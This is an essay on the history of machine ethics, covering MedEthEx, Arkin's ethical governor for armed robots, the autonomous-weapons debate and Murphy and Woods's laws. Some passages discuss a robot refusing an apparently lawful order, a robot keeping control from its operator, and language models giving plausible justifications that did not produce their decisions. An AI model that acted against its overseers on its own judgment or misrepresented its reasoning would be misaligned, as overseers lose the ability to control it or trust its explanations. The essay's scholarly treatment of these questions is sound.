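The researchers assumed that the robots do whatever the code obliges them to. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, checks whether the code guarantees the best outcome, in which the first patient is alive and the second is out of pain. It finds a proof only for code O*. Code O contains nothing objectionable, but it doesn't mention life support, so the first robot might switch it off. The method therefore exposes a gap in the rules before the robots start work, one that a few uneventful nights of testing might miss.

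A proof of this kind is reliable only if the code and the description of the ward are right. Under code J, the robot would kill the patient just as dependably. It would also give the wrong drug if its formulas were wrong about what the bottle contained. When a robot can't determine whether an action is permissible, it must stop and wait for people to decide, while the patient remains in pain.

People cause another difficulty, because they don't always do what they ought to, and Bringsjord and colleagues showed that standard deontic logic can't cope with this. Their example goes back to a 1963 paradox by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Let s mean that a surgeon called Jones operates, and t that he tells the patient he is going to. O(p) means that p ought to be the case, → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". All four of these statements can be true together:

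1. O(s): Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O(¬t): if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: he doesn't operate.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply O(t), so Jones ought to tell the patient. The last two imply O(¬t), so he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow both, so an ordinary situation has produced a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that relies on proofs could prove every action permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues knew of logics that avoid the paradox and were trying to mechanise them.

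They were less worried about speed, because they estimated that one hospital would need no more than four million formulas, which computers could already handle. They also advised against using robots in life-or-death situations when nobody can state the governing principles in clear English. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots, designed soon afterwards, also checks actions against encoded rules.

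### A Kantian machine

While the Rensselaer group let users choose the ethical code, the philosopher Thomas Powers asked whether a machine could derive its own rules from a single principle. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that they could will to be a universal law. The principle looks promising for a computer because it provides a test and doesn't need a list of forbidden acts. The machine would apply its maxim to everyone, check for a contradiction, and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

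Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three versions of the test. In the simplest, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts and checks for consistency. His symposium paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, had already raised the main problem with this version, that it may forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Kant's example was borrowing money with a false promise to repay it. "Everyone may borrow money and not repay it" contains no logical contradiction. The machine can find the contradiction only if it knows that lenders would stop believing such promises, so it needs the common sense that Moor said computers lacked.

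The second version therefore adds common-sense reasoning, using logics in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it gets new information. A robot might conclude that it should keep an appointment, then withdraw that conclusion when it finds an injured person on the way. In the third version, the machine compares each new maxim with those it already accepts, much as people revise their beliefs. But if two maxims conflict, the machine needs a better reason to keep one than having accepted it first. Powers analyzed these options but did not present a working program.

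### A patient who refuses treatment

The first program the Andersons and Armen built was JEREMY, named after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it multiplies each person's likely pleasure, on a scale from 2 to −2, by a probability of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and adds up the results. For example, if a man would very probably get great pleasure from playing loud music, that counts as 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If two neighbours would very probably find it somewhat unpleasant, each counts as −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. The total is zero, so JEREMY would rate playing the music and keeping silent equally.

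A machine can do utilitarian calculations more strictly and impartially than a person, but the team rejected utilitarianism because it could justify killing one person to save five. They preferred the approach of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who listed seven duties in 1930, including keeping promises and avoiding harm. Each duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger, and the team worried that people would use this to excuse whatever they wanted to do. They hoped a program could find a better method by learning from cases on which ethicists agree.

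They tried this in MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on one medical dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing treatment on the patient is not an option. Three duties are involved:

- Avoiding harm runs from −2, if the action will probably allow severe harm that the worker could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
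- Doing good also runs from −2 to +2, according to how much the patient's quality of life is likely to gain or lose.
- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that isn't fully the patient's own, and +2 for accepting one that is. A fully autonomous patient understands the situation and is free from outside pressure, and from inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

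The team trained the program on four cases. The numbers in the table are the scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| The patient refuses | Trying again | Accepting | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
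| 3. Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| 4. Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast; his doctor suspects depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

MedEthEx uses the differences between the two actions' scores. In case 1, the scores for accepting minus those for trying again are −4, −4 and 3. This is a positive example because the first action, accepting, is better. Swapping the actions gives 4, 4 and −3, a negative example.

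The program then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of numerical weights. It starts from the absurdly general hypothesis that every action is better than every other, and narrows this until the hypothesis covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Let h, b and a be the differences for harm, benefit and autonomy. MedEthEx learned that the first action is better if at least one of these conditions is true:

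1. a ≥ 3
2. h ≥ −1, b ≥ −3 and a ≥ −1
3. h ≥ 1 and a ≥ −2
4. b ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2

The worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal.

Suppose a woman refuses an injection because of an irrational fear of needles. The injection would prevent some harm but wouldn't otherwise improve her life. Trying again to persuade her scores +1, 0 and −1, and accepting her refusal scores −1, 0 and +1, so the differences in favour of trying again are h = 2, b = 0 and a = −2. The third condition is true, so the program would advise trying again.

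### What eighteen cases can show

This dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because it involves three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues reported that the rule learned from four of them gave the right answer in the other 14. They took the right answers from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on making decisions for patients, and from their own project's ethicist, whose views they said reflected a general consensus. The rule was therefore learned from and tested against the same people's judgments.

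Twelve of the 14 test cases were easy because their answers followed from the training cases. In eight of these, the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and training case 1 settles them. If a doctor must accept a refusal that will kill the patient, the doctor must also accept one with less at stake. Similar reasoning from the other training cases settles four more. The program had to go beyond the training cases only in the remaining two, where the decision isn't fully autonomous, the treatment would prevent slight or severe harm, and no other benefit is at stake.

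The woman who fears needles is one of them, and her case is important to the team's conclusion. They wrote that the learned rule supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. But a rule that gives harm and benefit equal weight fits the four training cases just as well. Under this rule, when a decision isn't fully autonomous, the doctor tries again if the levels of harm and benefit at stake, each from 0 to 2, add up to at least 2. Of the 18 cases, hers is the only one where the two rules give different answers. MedEthEx arrived at its rule because the learning software favored conditions that restrict as few duties as possible. The support for Ross therefore comes from the ethicists' answer to that one case, and the program agrees with them partly because of how the software was designed.

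The experiment shows that a program can turn a set of consistent judgments into a short rule that people can read and criticise. Philosophers could find such a rule useful because they can easily look for counterexamples to it. The method hasn't been shown to work with more duties or more disagreement. Each duty's difference can take nine values, so three duties allow 729 combinations and Ross's seven would allow almost 4.8 million.

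The people who choose the training cases determine what ethics the program learns. The team replied to this objection that the program can learn only as far as experts agree, that new cases can correct the rule it learns, and that an advisory program can leave disputed decisions to its user. They began with medicine partly because they thought ethicists agreed more there than in other fields. Later evidence suggests that they overestimated the agreement. According to Winfield and colleagues, the Andersons showed the decisions of a later program, GenEth, to five ethicists, who agreed with 75% to 100% of them depending on the subject. Patients' refusal of treatment was the most contested subject.

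The scores matter at least as much as the cases. In case 4, if the doctor decides that the man has thought about his appearance for years and is sure of what he wants, accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy instead of +1. The difference rises to 3, and this one-point change reverses the program's advice, so that it now tells the doctor to accept. The doctor who enters the score is also the one who recommended the surgery. MedEthEx asks its user a series of questions to make the scoring more consistent, but someone still has to judge whether a patient is resigned or depressed. The program avoids Moor's objection about common sense by leaving such judgments to people.

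By 2007 the Andersons had put the same rule into a program that acts on its own. EthEl reminds old people to take their medicine and notifies an overseer, probably a doctor, if they refuse. The doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The harm score rises as the hours pass, until the rule favours reporting to the doctor. The Andersons treated reporting as equivalent to trying again to persuade the patient. A patient might well disagree, because persuasion leaves the decision with her, while a report also tells someone else what she has done. None of the four training cases involved telling someone else.

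Meier, Hein and colleagues describe a later medical adviser from Munich in *METHAD*. It covers a range of dilemmas, and they too had to explain why choosing a moral theory for it was difficult. Progress with robots was slower. By 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical machines, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics.

### Acting ethically without understanding

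Many people would say that MedEthEx isn't doing ethics because it has no concept of a patient. Friedman and Kahn had argued in 1992 that computers can't be moral agents because they have no intentions. Moor answered by comparing ethics with chess. A chess program isn't conscious and has no free will, but it plays well because it gets the right information and processes it properly. He suggested that free will seems important to us because people have to overcome temptation, whereas engineers could build a robot that isn't tempted. He thought that a robot without empathy might still infer people's needs from their behaviour, and that if it did wrong, its owners could repair it instead of punishing it.

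The chess comparison is limited because everybody agrees on what counts as checkmate, while ethical standards are fuzzier. Moor recognized this and proposed judging a robot mainly by the reasons it gives. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, people could gradually learn to trust it within a particular area. Allen and colleagues discussed a test that looks only at actions. A judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's action and one of a machine's, and the machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. They saw that this might set the standard too low, since people often behave badly.

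Allen and colleagues disagreed about whether a computer could have a mind, but they thought engineers could make machines behave acceptably without settling the question. They were right about a patient's immediate safety, which depends on what the machine does. But Friedman and Kahn's argument still holds on who is responsible for the result, because a machine without understanding can't take over the responsibility of the people who deployed it.

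Moor also pointed out that a machine's competence isn't enough to justify handing it a decision. A person could reasonably want to choose her own dinner even if a robot were very good at choosing it for her. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought that focusing on autonomous machines distracted people from other ways to deal with the moral problems of powerful technology. Some writers on existential risk went further and called machine ethics the wrong approach.

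### Principles in systems that learn

Large language models have changed which parts of this work are difficult. A model can apply a principle written in English to a situation for which nobody has entered scores. It has also learned much of the everyday knowledge that Moor found lacking in 2007, such as how heat affects insulin.

Sanwoolu (2025) revives the idea of a Kantian machine in *Kantian deontology for AI*. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems lack the practical judgment a person uses to form a maxim, but argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can do an equivalent job because they can form maxims that take the morally important facts into account. If so, they would supply the knowledge missing from Powers's simplest test, that lenders stop believing false promises.

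The drawback is that the principle no longer determines the answer in a way people can check. Moor's proposal to judge a machine by its reasons is also less convincing for a language model trained on large amounts of human argument, because it can write a persuasive justification whether or not that reasoning produced its decision. A doctor can work through MedEthEx's four conditions on paper and see which one led to the advice, but a hospital using a language model has to rely mainly on testing it on many cases. Bringsjord and colleagues considered that kind of evidence too weak for a robot that can switch off life support.

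## Armed robots and the laws of war, 2007 to 2012

Bringsjord and colleagues had advised against using robots in life-or-death situations unless someone could state the governing principles in clear English. Governments had written down many of those principles for war long before. Under treaties such as the Geneva Conventions, soldiers may attack only fighters and military targets, and the harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Armies add rules of engagement for each operation. Ronald Arkin, a founding chair of the IEEE's committee on roboethics, set out to write software that would make an armed robot follow these rules. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argued that no robot could follow them.

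### Robots in Iraq

Military robots became the most disputed subject in the engineers' magazines and workshops partly because so many were already in use. American forces had no robots on the ground when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* gives 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later, and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. In *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Sharkey (2008) put the number in Iraq at just over 4,000, which doesn't match the Brookings count but still shows fast growth.

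Most of the ground robots dealt with roadside bombs. Sharkey (2009) writes in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* that only three carried guns, which soldiers fired by remote control. Armed Predator and Reaper aircraft could navigate and search for targets by themselves, but operators in Nevada decided when to fire.

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy, described two weapons that could already fire without human approval: a South Korean sentry robot that could identify intruders, and the Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles. The report also mentioned a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14.

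The US government had published plans for many more unmanned weapons. Congress wanted a third of long-range strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Unmanned vehicles can still be driven remotely, but Sharkey pointed out that the Army also wanted one soldier to be able to launch a large robot attack. One person can't steer several robots at once, so the plan required robots that could act alone. Lin and colleagues noticed that the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

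The armed forces also paid for much of the research on the ethics of these weapons. The Army gave Arkin $290,000 over three years, according to HistoryNet, and the Navy funded Lin and colleagues. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, listed 26 talks Arkin had given, including some at the roboethics workshop in Rome and a joint ACM and IEEE conference, and others at a naval weapons centre and to the Army Science Board. Sharkey thought AI researchers who took on military projects should consider their own responsibilities.

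### What roboticists would accept

Arkin began by asking people what they thought. *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, which he wrote with Lilia Moshkina, a graduate student in his laboratory, distinguished two ways of using an armed robot. It defined a "robot acting as an extension of a human soldier" as one whose operator keeps authority over lethal force. An autonomous robot, by contrast, needs people only to assign its mission and decides for itself when to kill.

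The survey ran online until October 2007. Moshkina and Arkin explain in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* that they recruited roboticists through the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's newsletter and magazine, and with handouts at ICRA and two other robotics events. They reached other people through internet groups and articles in magazines such as *The Economist*. They also wrote to 268 politicians in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. In all, 430 people gave usable answers, and 234 of them said they had experience in robotics research.

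The table shows the percentage of these roboticists who agreed or strongly agreed that each use was acceptable.

| Use | Human soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six military roles | 86 | 74 | 53 |
| Reconnaissance | 92 | 94 | 88 |
| Crowd control | 79 | 57 | 31 |
| Taking human life, average of four situations | 65 | 54 | 31 |
| Taking human life in covert operations at home | 53 | 44 | 24 |

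Roboticists had little objection to autonomous scouts, but fewer than a third accepted autonomous killing, even though they were supposed to assume that the robot obeyed the law. Moshkina and Arkin had asked about taking life "in a manner consistent with the existing laws of war". Some of those who objected may have doubted that a robot would obey the law, and others may have opposed letting any machine decide to kill.

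If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 79% of respondents would hold senior officers significantly responsible, and 71% would hold the robot's designer significantly responsible. If a soldier had been controlling the robot, only 42% would blame the designer. For the autonomous robot, 40% would hold the robot itself significantly responsible, about twice the share of computer science students who had consistently blamed computers in Friedman and Millett's interviews.

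These figures don't show what roboticists in general believed. The respondents chose to take part, 89% were men, and almost half were in their twenties. A quarter of those counted as roboticists did not report significant experience with robots. On whether taking life in war is acceptable, by soldiers or robots, roboticists raised in the United States averaged 2.4 on a scale from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement, and those raised elsewhere averaged 3.3. Just over half were American, so a more international sample would probably have been less accepting. Another 87 people did not finish the survey, and many of them stopped at the questions about which uses were acceptable. Moshkina and Arkin attributed this mostly to discomfort with the subject, which suggests that the survey lost some of the people most opposed to armed robots.

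### Arkin's argument

Arkin did not expect robots to behave perfectly in war, but he was convinced that they could behave better than soldiers. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gave an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will eventually use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers often break the laws of war, even after training.
3. They do so largely because of fear, anger, revenge and the need to protect themselves, which a robot need not share.
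4. Robots will have better sensors than people and will combine information from more sources before firing.
5. Engineers can turn the laws of war into rules that a robot applies as it acts.
6. Robots that obeyed the law better than soldiers would kill fewer civilians, so engineers should try to build them.

For the first step Arkin relied mostly on history and on pessimistic remarks by Kant, Freud and others. Wars will almost certainly continue, but it doesn't follow that armies will use every weapon they can build. Many governments have given up landmines and cluster bombs.

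He had better evidence about soldiers. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% of soldiers and Marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, which supports the third step. But the survey measured attitudes and mostly lesser abuses, so it doesn't show how many civilians soldiers killed unlawfully, which is the number robots would have to improve on. More than a quarter of the troops had also faced ethical situations in which they didn't know what to do, and programmers would have to decide what a robot should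 do in the same situations.

Arkin's best point is that a robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. It can wait or move closer for a better look, and a commander can sacrifice it. This is also true of a remotely controlled robot, so it supports using robots but doesn't show that they should decide whom to kill. To justify autonomy, Arkin needed to show that operators are also unreliable. He cited reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and worried that distance lets people pretend they aren't killing anyone. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) likewise placed military robots in a long series of weapons, from stones to missiles, that have made killing easier by separating fighters from their enemies.

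### The ethical governor

Arkin's group tested the fifth step by building a prototype. They called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the parts of the robot that carry it out, and works in this order:

1. The robot's perception system classifies a possible target, for example as a combatant, and estimates how certain it is. The certainty has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
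2. The governor turns what the robot knows into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It compares these statements with its prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation to attack, which comes from the rules of engagement for that mission. If it finds none, it also blocks the attack.
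5. It estimates the damage, and searches for a weapon and a release point that keep this below a limit.
6. It permits the attack or blocks it, and in the second case reports which rule was responsible.

Let each p be a condition that forbids an attack and each o one that requires it. D is the expected harm to civilians and buildings, N is the military importance of the target from 1 to 5, and L(N) is the harm allowed at that level. The governor permits an attack only if

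¬(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ) ∧ D ≤ L(N),

where ¬ means "not", ∨ "or" and ∧ "and". The prohibitions work much like Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints. The obligations are an extra safeguard, because the robot can't attack merely because no rule forbids it. In the prototype, a target of importance 1 justified no harm to civilians or their buildings, importance 2 a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 even a high level.

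One test used a simulated aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The aircraft's controller tried to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain. The aircraft found an enemy convoy inside a permitted zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy itself, and one required the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The convoy had an importance of 2, so the governor could permit only a little harm to civilians.

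It starts with the bomb, the most effective weapon, and tries different release points. It rejects one because the blast would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. It also has to avoid the apartment building, where the damage would exceed the limit. Eventually it finds a point from which the bomb would destroy the convoy and spare both buildings. The governor permits the attack, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

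A Hellfire missile might have spared the taxi. The researchers assumed that it could harm civilians within 20 feet and had a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, while the bomb could harm civilians within 2,000 feet and had a 90% chance. The program never compared the two, because it tries the most effective weapon first and stops when it finds an acceptable way to use it. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon. A better search could include this comparison, but the example shows how easily a program can follow its encoded rules without applying all of the law.

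The simulation showed that a program can apply rules of this kind in a fixed order and report why it blocked an attack. It did not test whether a robot can recognise a convoy, since the simulator supplied that information. The researchers invented the damage limits and weapon figures for the demonstration, and nobody compared the governor's decisions with those of soldiers. Arkin's group acknowledged that the approach assumed accurate identification of targets. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still raises the question of how anyone could ensure accurate identification when fighters don't wear uniforms.

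*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally regard Arkin's ethical governor as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning, although MedEthEx had produced its advice on patients three years earlier. Arkin later helped rebuild the governor for health care, to monitor interactions between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

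### Telling a fighter from a civilian

Sharkey's main objection was that the simulator had supplied information that real robots would lack. He gave three reasons for arguing that robots had no way to tell a fighter from a civilian.

The robots' cameras, lasers and heat detectors might show that something was a person, but not much more. Face-recognition programs worked in laboratories but failed on people moving about in real time. The Navy had considered avoiding this problem by having machines attack only other machines and weapons. Sharkey replied that a robot that can't recognise a civilian may not recognise a weapon either, and might shoot a child who points her ice cream at it to share it.

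Programmers also had no usable definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines one essentially as a person who is not a combatant, and anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Soldiers can apply this definition with common sense, but a programmer who writes "if civilian, do not shoot" still has to specify how the computer should recognize a civilian.

Finally, Sharkey argued that recognising a fighter often depends on understanding people's intentions, as with children forced to carry empty rifles or insurgents burying their dead. By coincidence, Arkin's group had tested a case like the second in their other published scenario. The aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery is a cultural landmark. The governor had no rule about funerals, and the landmark rule would not have protected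 soldiers burying a comrade in an open field.

Arkin agreed that identifying targets was difficult and listed it among the "daunting problems" he had not solved. He replied that soldiers also find it hard in combat, so critics should not demand perfection from robots. He also argued that a robot can hold its fire when unsure, since it doesn't need to defend itself, and he expected future robots to have much better sensors.

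The second reply helps only if the robot can detect its own uncertainty. If a program assigns high confidence to a wrong judgment, the threshold won't stop it from firing. The threshold is also hard to set when fighting insurgents, whom soldiers themselves often can't identify. If commanders set it high, the robot will rarely fire and they will see little use for it, but if they set it low, the robot will kill more civilians.

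Arkin was right that machine perception would improve. *The art of war*, in The Engineer, reported that Sharkey thought AI was 50 years from reliably telling friend from foe. But the 2012 ImageNet contest included rifles and ice cream among its thousand categories, and programs soon became good at it. Better recognition addresses much of the objection about sensors but not the one about intentions, because a photograph of a child with a rifle doesn't show whether the rifle is loaded or who made her carry it.

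Sharkey also objected on the grounds of proportionality, the rule that harm to civilians must not be excessive. There is no agreed way to measure how many civilian deaths a military gain is worth, so commanders have to use their judgment. The governor could apply the rule only because its designers had filled in a table of limits. They also gave it the importance of each target, although in war that depends on uncertain intelligence. Sharkey described a 2002 attack in Afghanistan in which the operators of a Predator drone mistook a man for Osama bin Laden. The missile killed three people who were reportedly collecting scrap metal. The example supports Sharkey because it shows how hard the judgment is, but it also supports Arkin because people made the mistake.

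He also saw that these weapons raised the problem of many hands. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) had already asked who would be responsible if such a weapon committed an atrocity.

Sharkey also worried about how armies would use Arkin's research. In the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, he warned that military public relations might use the promise of an "artificial conscience" to calm opposition to weapons that weren't ready. He had no evidence that this was happening, but a promise of safer weapons can affect policy before anyone has kept it.

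Despite his strong language, Sharkey did not say that every autonomous weapon must be illegal. His example was the BLU-108, a bomb that releases four warheads, each of which searches for hot objects such as vehicles. The warheads can't distinguish a tank from a bus, but using the bomb can be lawful because a person chooses where to drop it and it covers only a small area. A mobile robot, however, could travel until its fuel ran out. Sharkey wanted governments to severely restrict or ban such robots, at least until they had discussed how a robot could pass a test for recognising innocent people.

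### Testing robots before using them

Lin and colleagues took a position between Arkin's and Sharkey's, though closer to Arkin's. They accepted Arkin's standard that a robot should do better than soldiers but need not be perfect. Sharkey's doubts, however, persuaded them that a robot needed long testing before any army used it. They wanted a robot to first pass increasingly difficult tests in places without people, and to meet civilians only at the end. They thought it acceptable to use the robot once its mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's.

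They also considered limiting where robots fight. An army could use them first in areas of heavy combat that civilians had presumably left, or to guard a perimeter that everyone knew was closed. This avoids much of the identification problem, but only if the civilians really have gone, and old and sick people often can't leave.

Lin and colleagues admitted that a robot can pass its tests and still make mistakes in the field. Their standard is also hard to apply because it requires knowing how often a typical soldier makes a fatal mistake. An average also doesn't show that a software fault, unlike one frightened soldier's mistake, is present in every copy of the robot. The fault that killed patients in Tyler, for example, was in other Therac-25 machines too.

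They were closer to Sharkey on the wording of the law. An instruction to minimise harm to civilians doesn't settle whether an army may kill five of them to reach one important commander, and a robot may need a specific number. They also described a case in which an officer orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents, but the robot's sensors detect children behind the wall. If the robot refuses, it may save the children, but it also disobeys an apparently lawful order. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 56% of roboticists thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order.

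The survey also found that 67% of roboticists expected robots to make wars easier to start. Lin and colleagues answered that this objection would also count against body armour and battlefield medicine, which make war less deadly for the side that has them. They were right that nobody should make war deadlier for soldiers to discourage it. But armour only reduces the risk to soldiers, while a force of robots could remove nearly all of it, so a government would have much less to fear from public opinion at home.

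### The call for a ban

In 2009 Sharkey, Sparrow, Peter Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigned for limits on armed robots. The next year, a British group agreed that nobody should design robots mainly to kill, except for national security. The dispute reached a much larger public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. They called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before any country had them. They argued, much as Sharkey had, that such weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality, and they did not think Arkin's governor would solve the problem.

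Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve weapons that select and attack people without an operator, both before development and again before use. The directive does not ban such weapons, and the word "appropriate" leaves the officials wide discretion. It also requires realistic testing, as Lin and colleagues had demanded.

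The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began publicly in 2013, and governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Company founders later joined the call for a ban, and *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) mentions an open letter from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries. By then the talks had met opposition from important military powers, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called a strong ban unlikely in the near term. The United States updated its directive in January 2023 and kept it in force. *Warfare* (September 2026) described a similar division, with many countries in favour of a ban and some still not agreeing to one, and gave this as a reason to regulate how armies use the weapons instead of banning them in advance.

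## Rules for the makers of robots, 2009 to 2011

Arkin wanted to build the laws of war into the robot. In the same years, two groups argued that rules for robots should mainly apply to the people who make and use them. In the summer of 2009, Robin Murphy, who took robots to disaster sites, and David Woods, who studied how people and automated systems fail together, published three laws to replace Asimov's in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. A year later, a workshop run by two British research councils drew up five principles for designers, builders and users of robots.

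### Three laws for people and robots together

Murphy, a professor at Texas A&M University, had found in her fieldwork that rescue robots were limited more by how badly they suited the people working with them than by their motors and sensors. She had also lost patience with colleagues who treated Asimov's laws as a design goal. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the blog of her rescue-robotics centre, CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was actually avoiding heat, including body heat. Murphy drafted her own laws one Saturday morning after reading Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, and reported that hate mail began as soon as the article came out.

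Murphy and Woods took the distinction between functional and operational morality from that book. A machine with functional morality makes moral decisions itself, as Asimov's robots do. Operational morality connects what a machine does to the decisions of the people who design, buy and deploy it. They thought this connection would matter no matter how autonomous robots became, because after an accident people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it.

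Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure anyone. "Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics" (2009) replaces it with a rule that forbids a person to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Some research groups preferred asking for forgiveness to asking for legal permission. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the permits it needed, and had to stop in Kansas.

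Professional standards also require a safety plan, checklists for emergencies and a black-box recorder, which the Genoa Roadmap had also recommended. Murphy and Woods suggested that developers imagine what a group of IEEE experts would write about their professionalism after an accident. They argued that developers could not excuse themselves by calling a disturbance unpredictable, since some disturbance is virtually certain. Nissenbaum had made much the same argument about software bugs.

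Murphy and Woods proposed replacing Asimov's law of obedience with a law that a robot "must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". Asimov's robots understood spoken orders, which real robots in 2009 could do only for narrow tasks. The law of obedience also left open whom a robot should obey. Under the new law, a robot might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. In a hospital corridor, it might say "excuse me" to a patient as well as avoid hitting them. Murphy and Woods called this ability responsiveness and thought it might be more important than autonomy.

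Murphy and Woods's version of the Third Law requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that control can pass smoothly to someone else and the other two laws are respected. Many expensive robots protected themselves less well than a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which detects stairs. Makers of bomb-disposal robots left all safety to a remote operator, who might be tired and saw everything late through a poor display. Murphy and Woods compared this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to make a robot refuse a dangerous movement unless its driver insists, but this requires extra sensors, which overconfident customers saw little reason to pay for.

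In a smooth transfer of control, whoever takes over knows what the machine was doing and has time to act. Control can pass from robot to person or from person to robot. When a person has no time to react, the robot may need to keep control, just as some aircraft software overrides a pilot whose command would take the plane outside its safe limits. Murphy and Woods noted the irony that a more autonomous robot has to be better at working with others.

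### A rescue robot loses its radio link

Suppose a firefighter drives a small tracked robot into a collapsed building. It finds a trapped woman, and then the radio link fails.

The law on deployment applies before the robot enters the rubble. Nobody can predict exactly where the signal will fail, but the team should expect it to fail somewhere. Murphy and Woods complained that robots still commonly lacked a reliable routine for returning when they lost the signal. A team with such a robot needs another arrangement, such as a cable, or should keep the robot outside.

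Once the robot loses its link to the operator, it needs the autonomy that the law on self-protection requires. It should stop before it falls into a hole, then retrace its path until the signal returns. When the signal returns, it should stay still, show the operator where it is and what it has done, and wait for the operator to take over. It shouldn't immediately follow the joystick, because the operator may have pushed it forward in frustration.

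While out of contact, the robot has to respond to the people around it. If another firefighter crawls in and needs the robot out of the way, it should let him move it. The woman has a different role and may not be entitled to drive the robot, but it should tell her that it has lost contact and is going back to report where she is.

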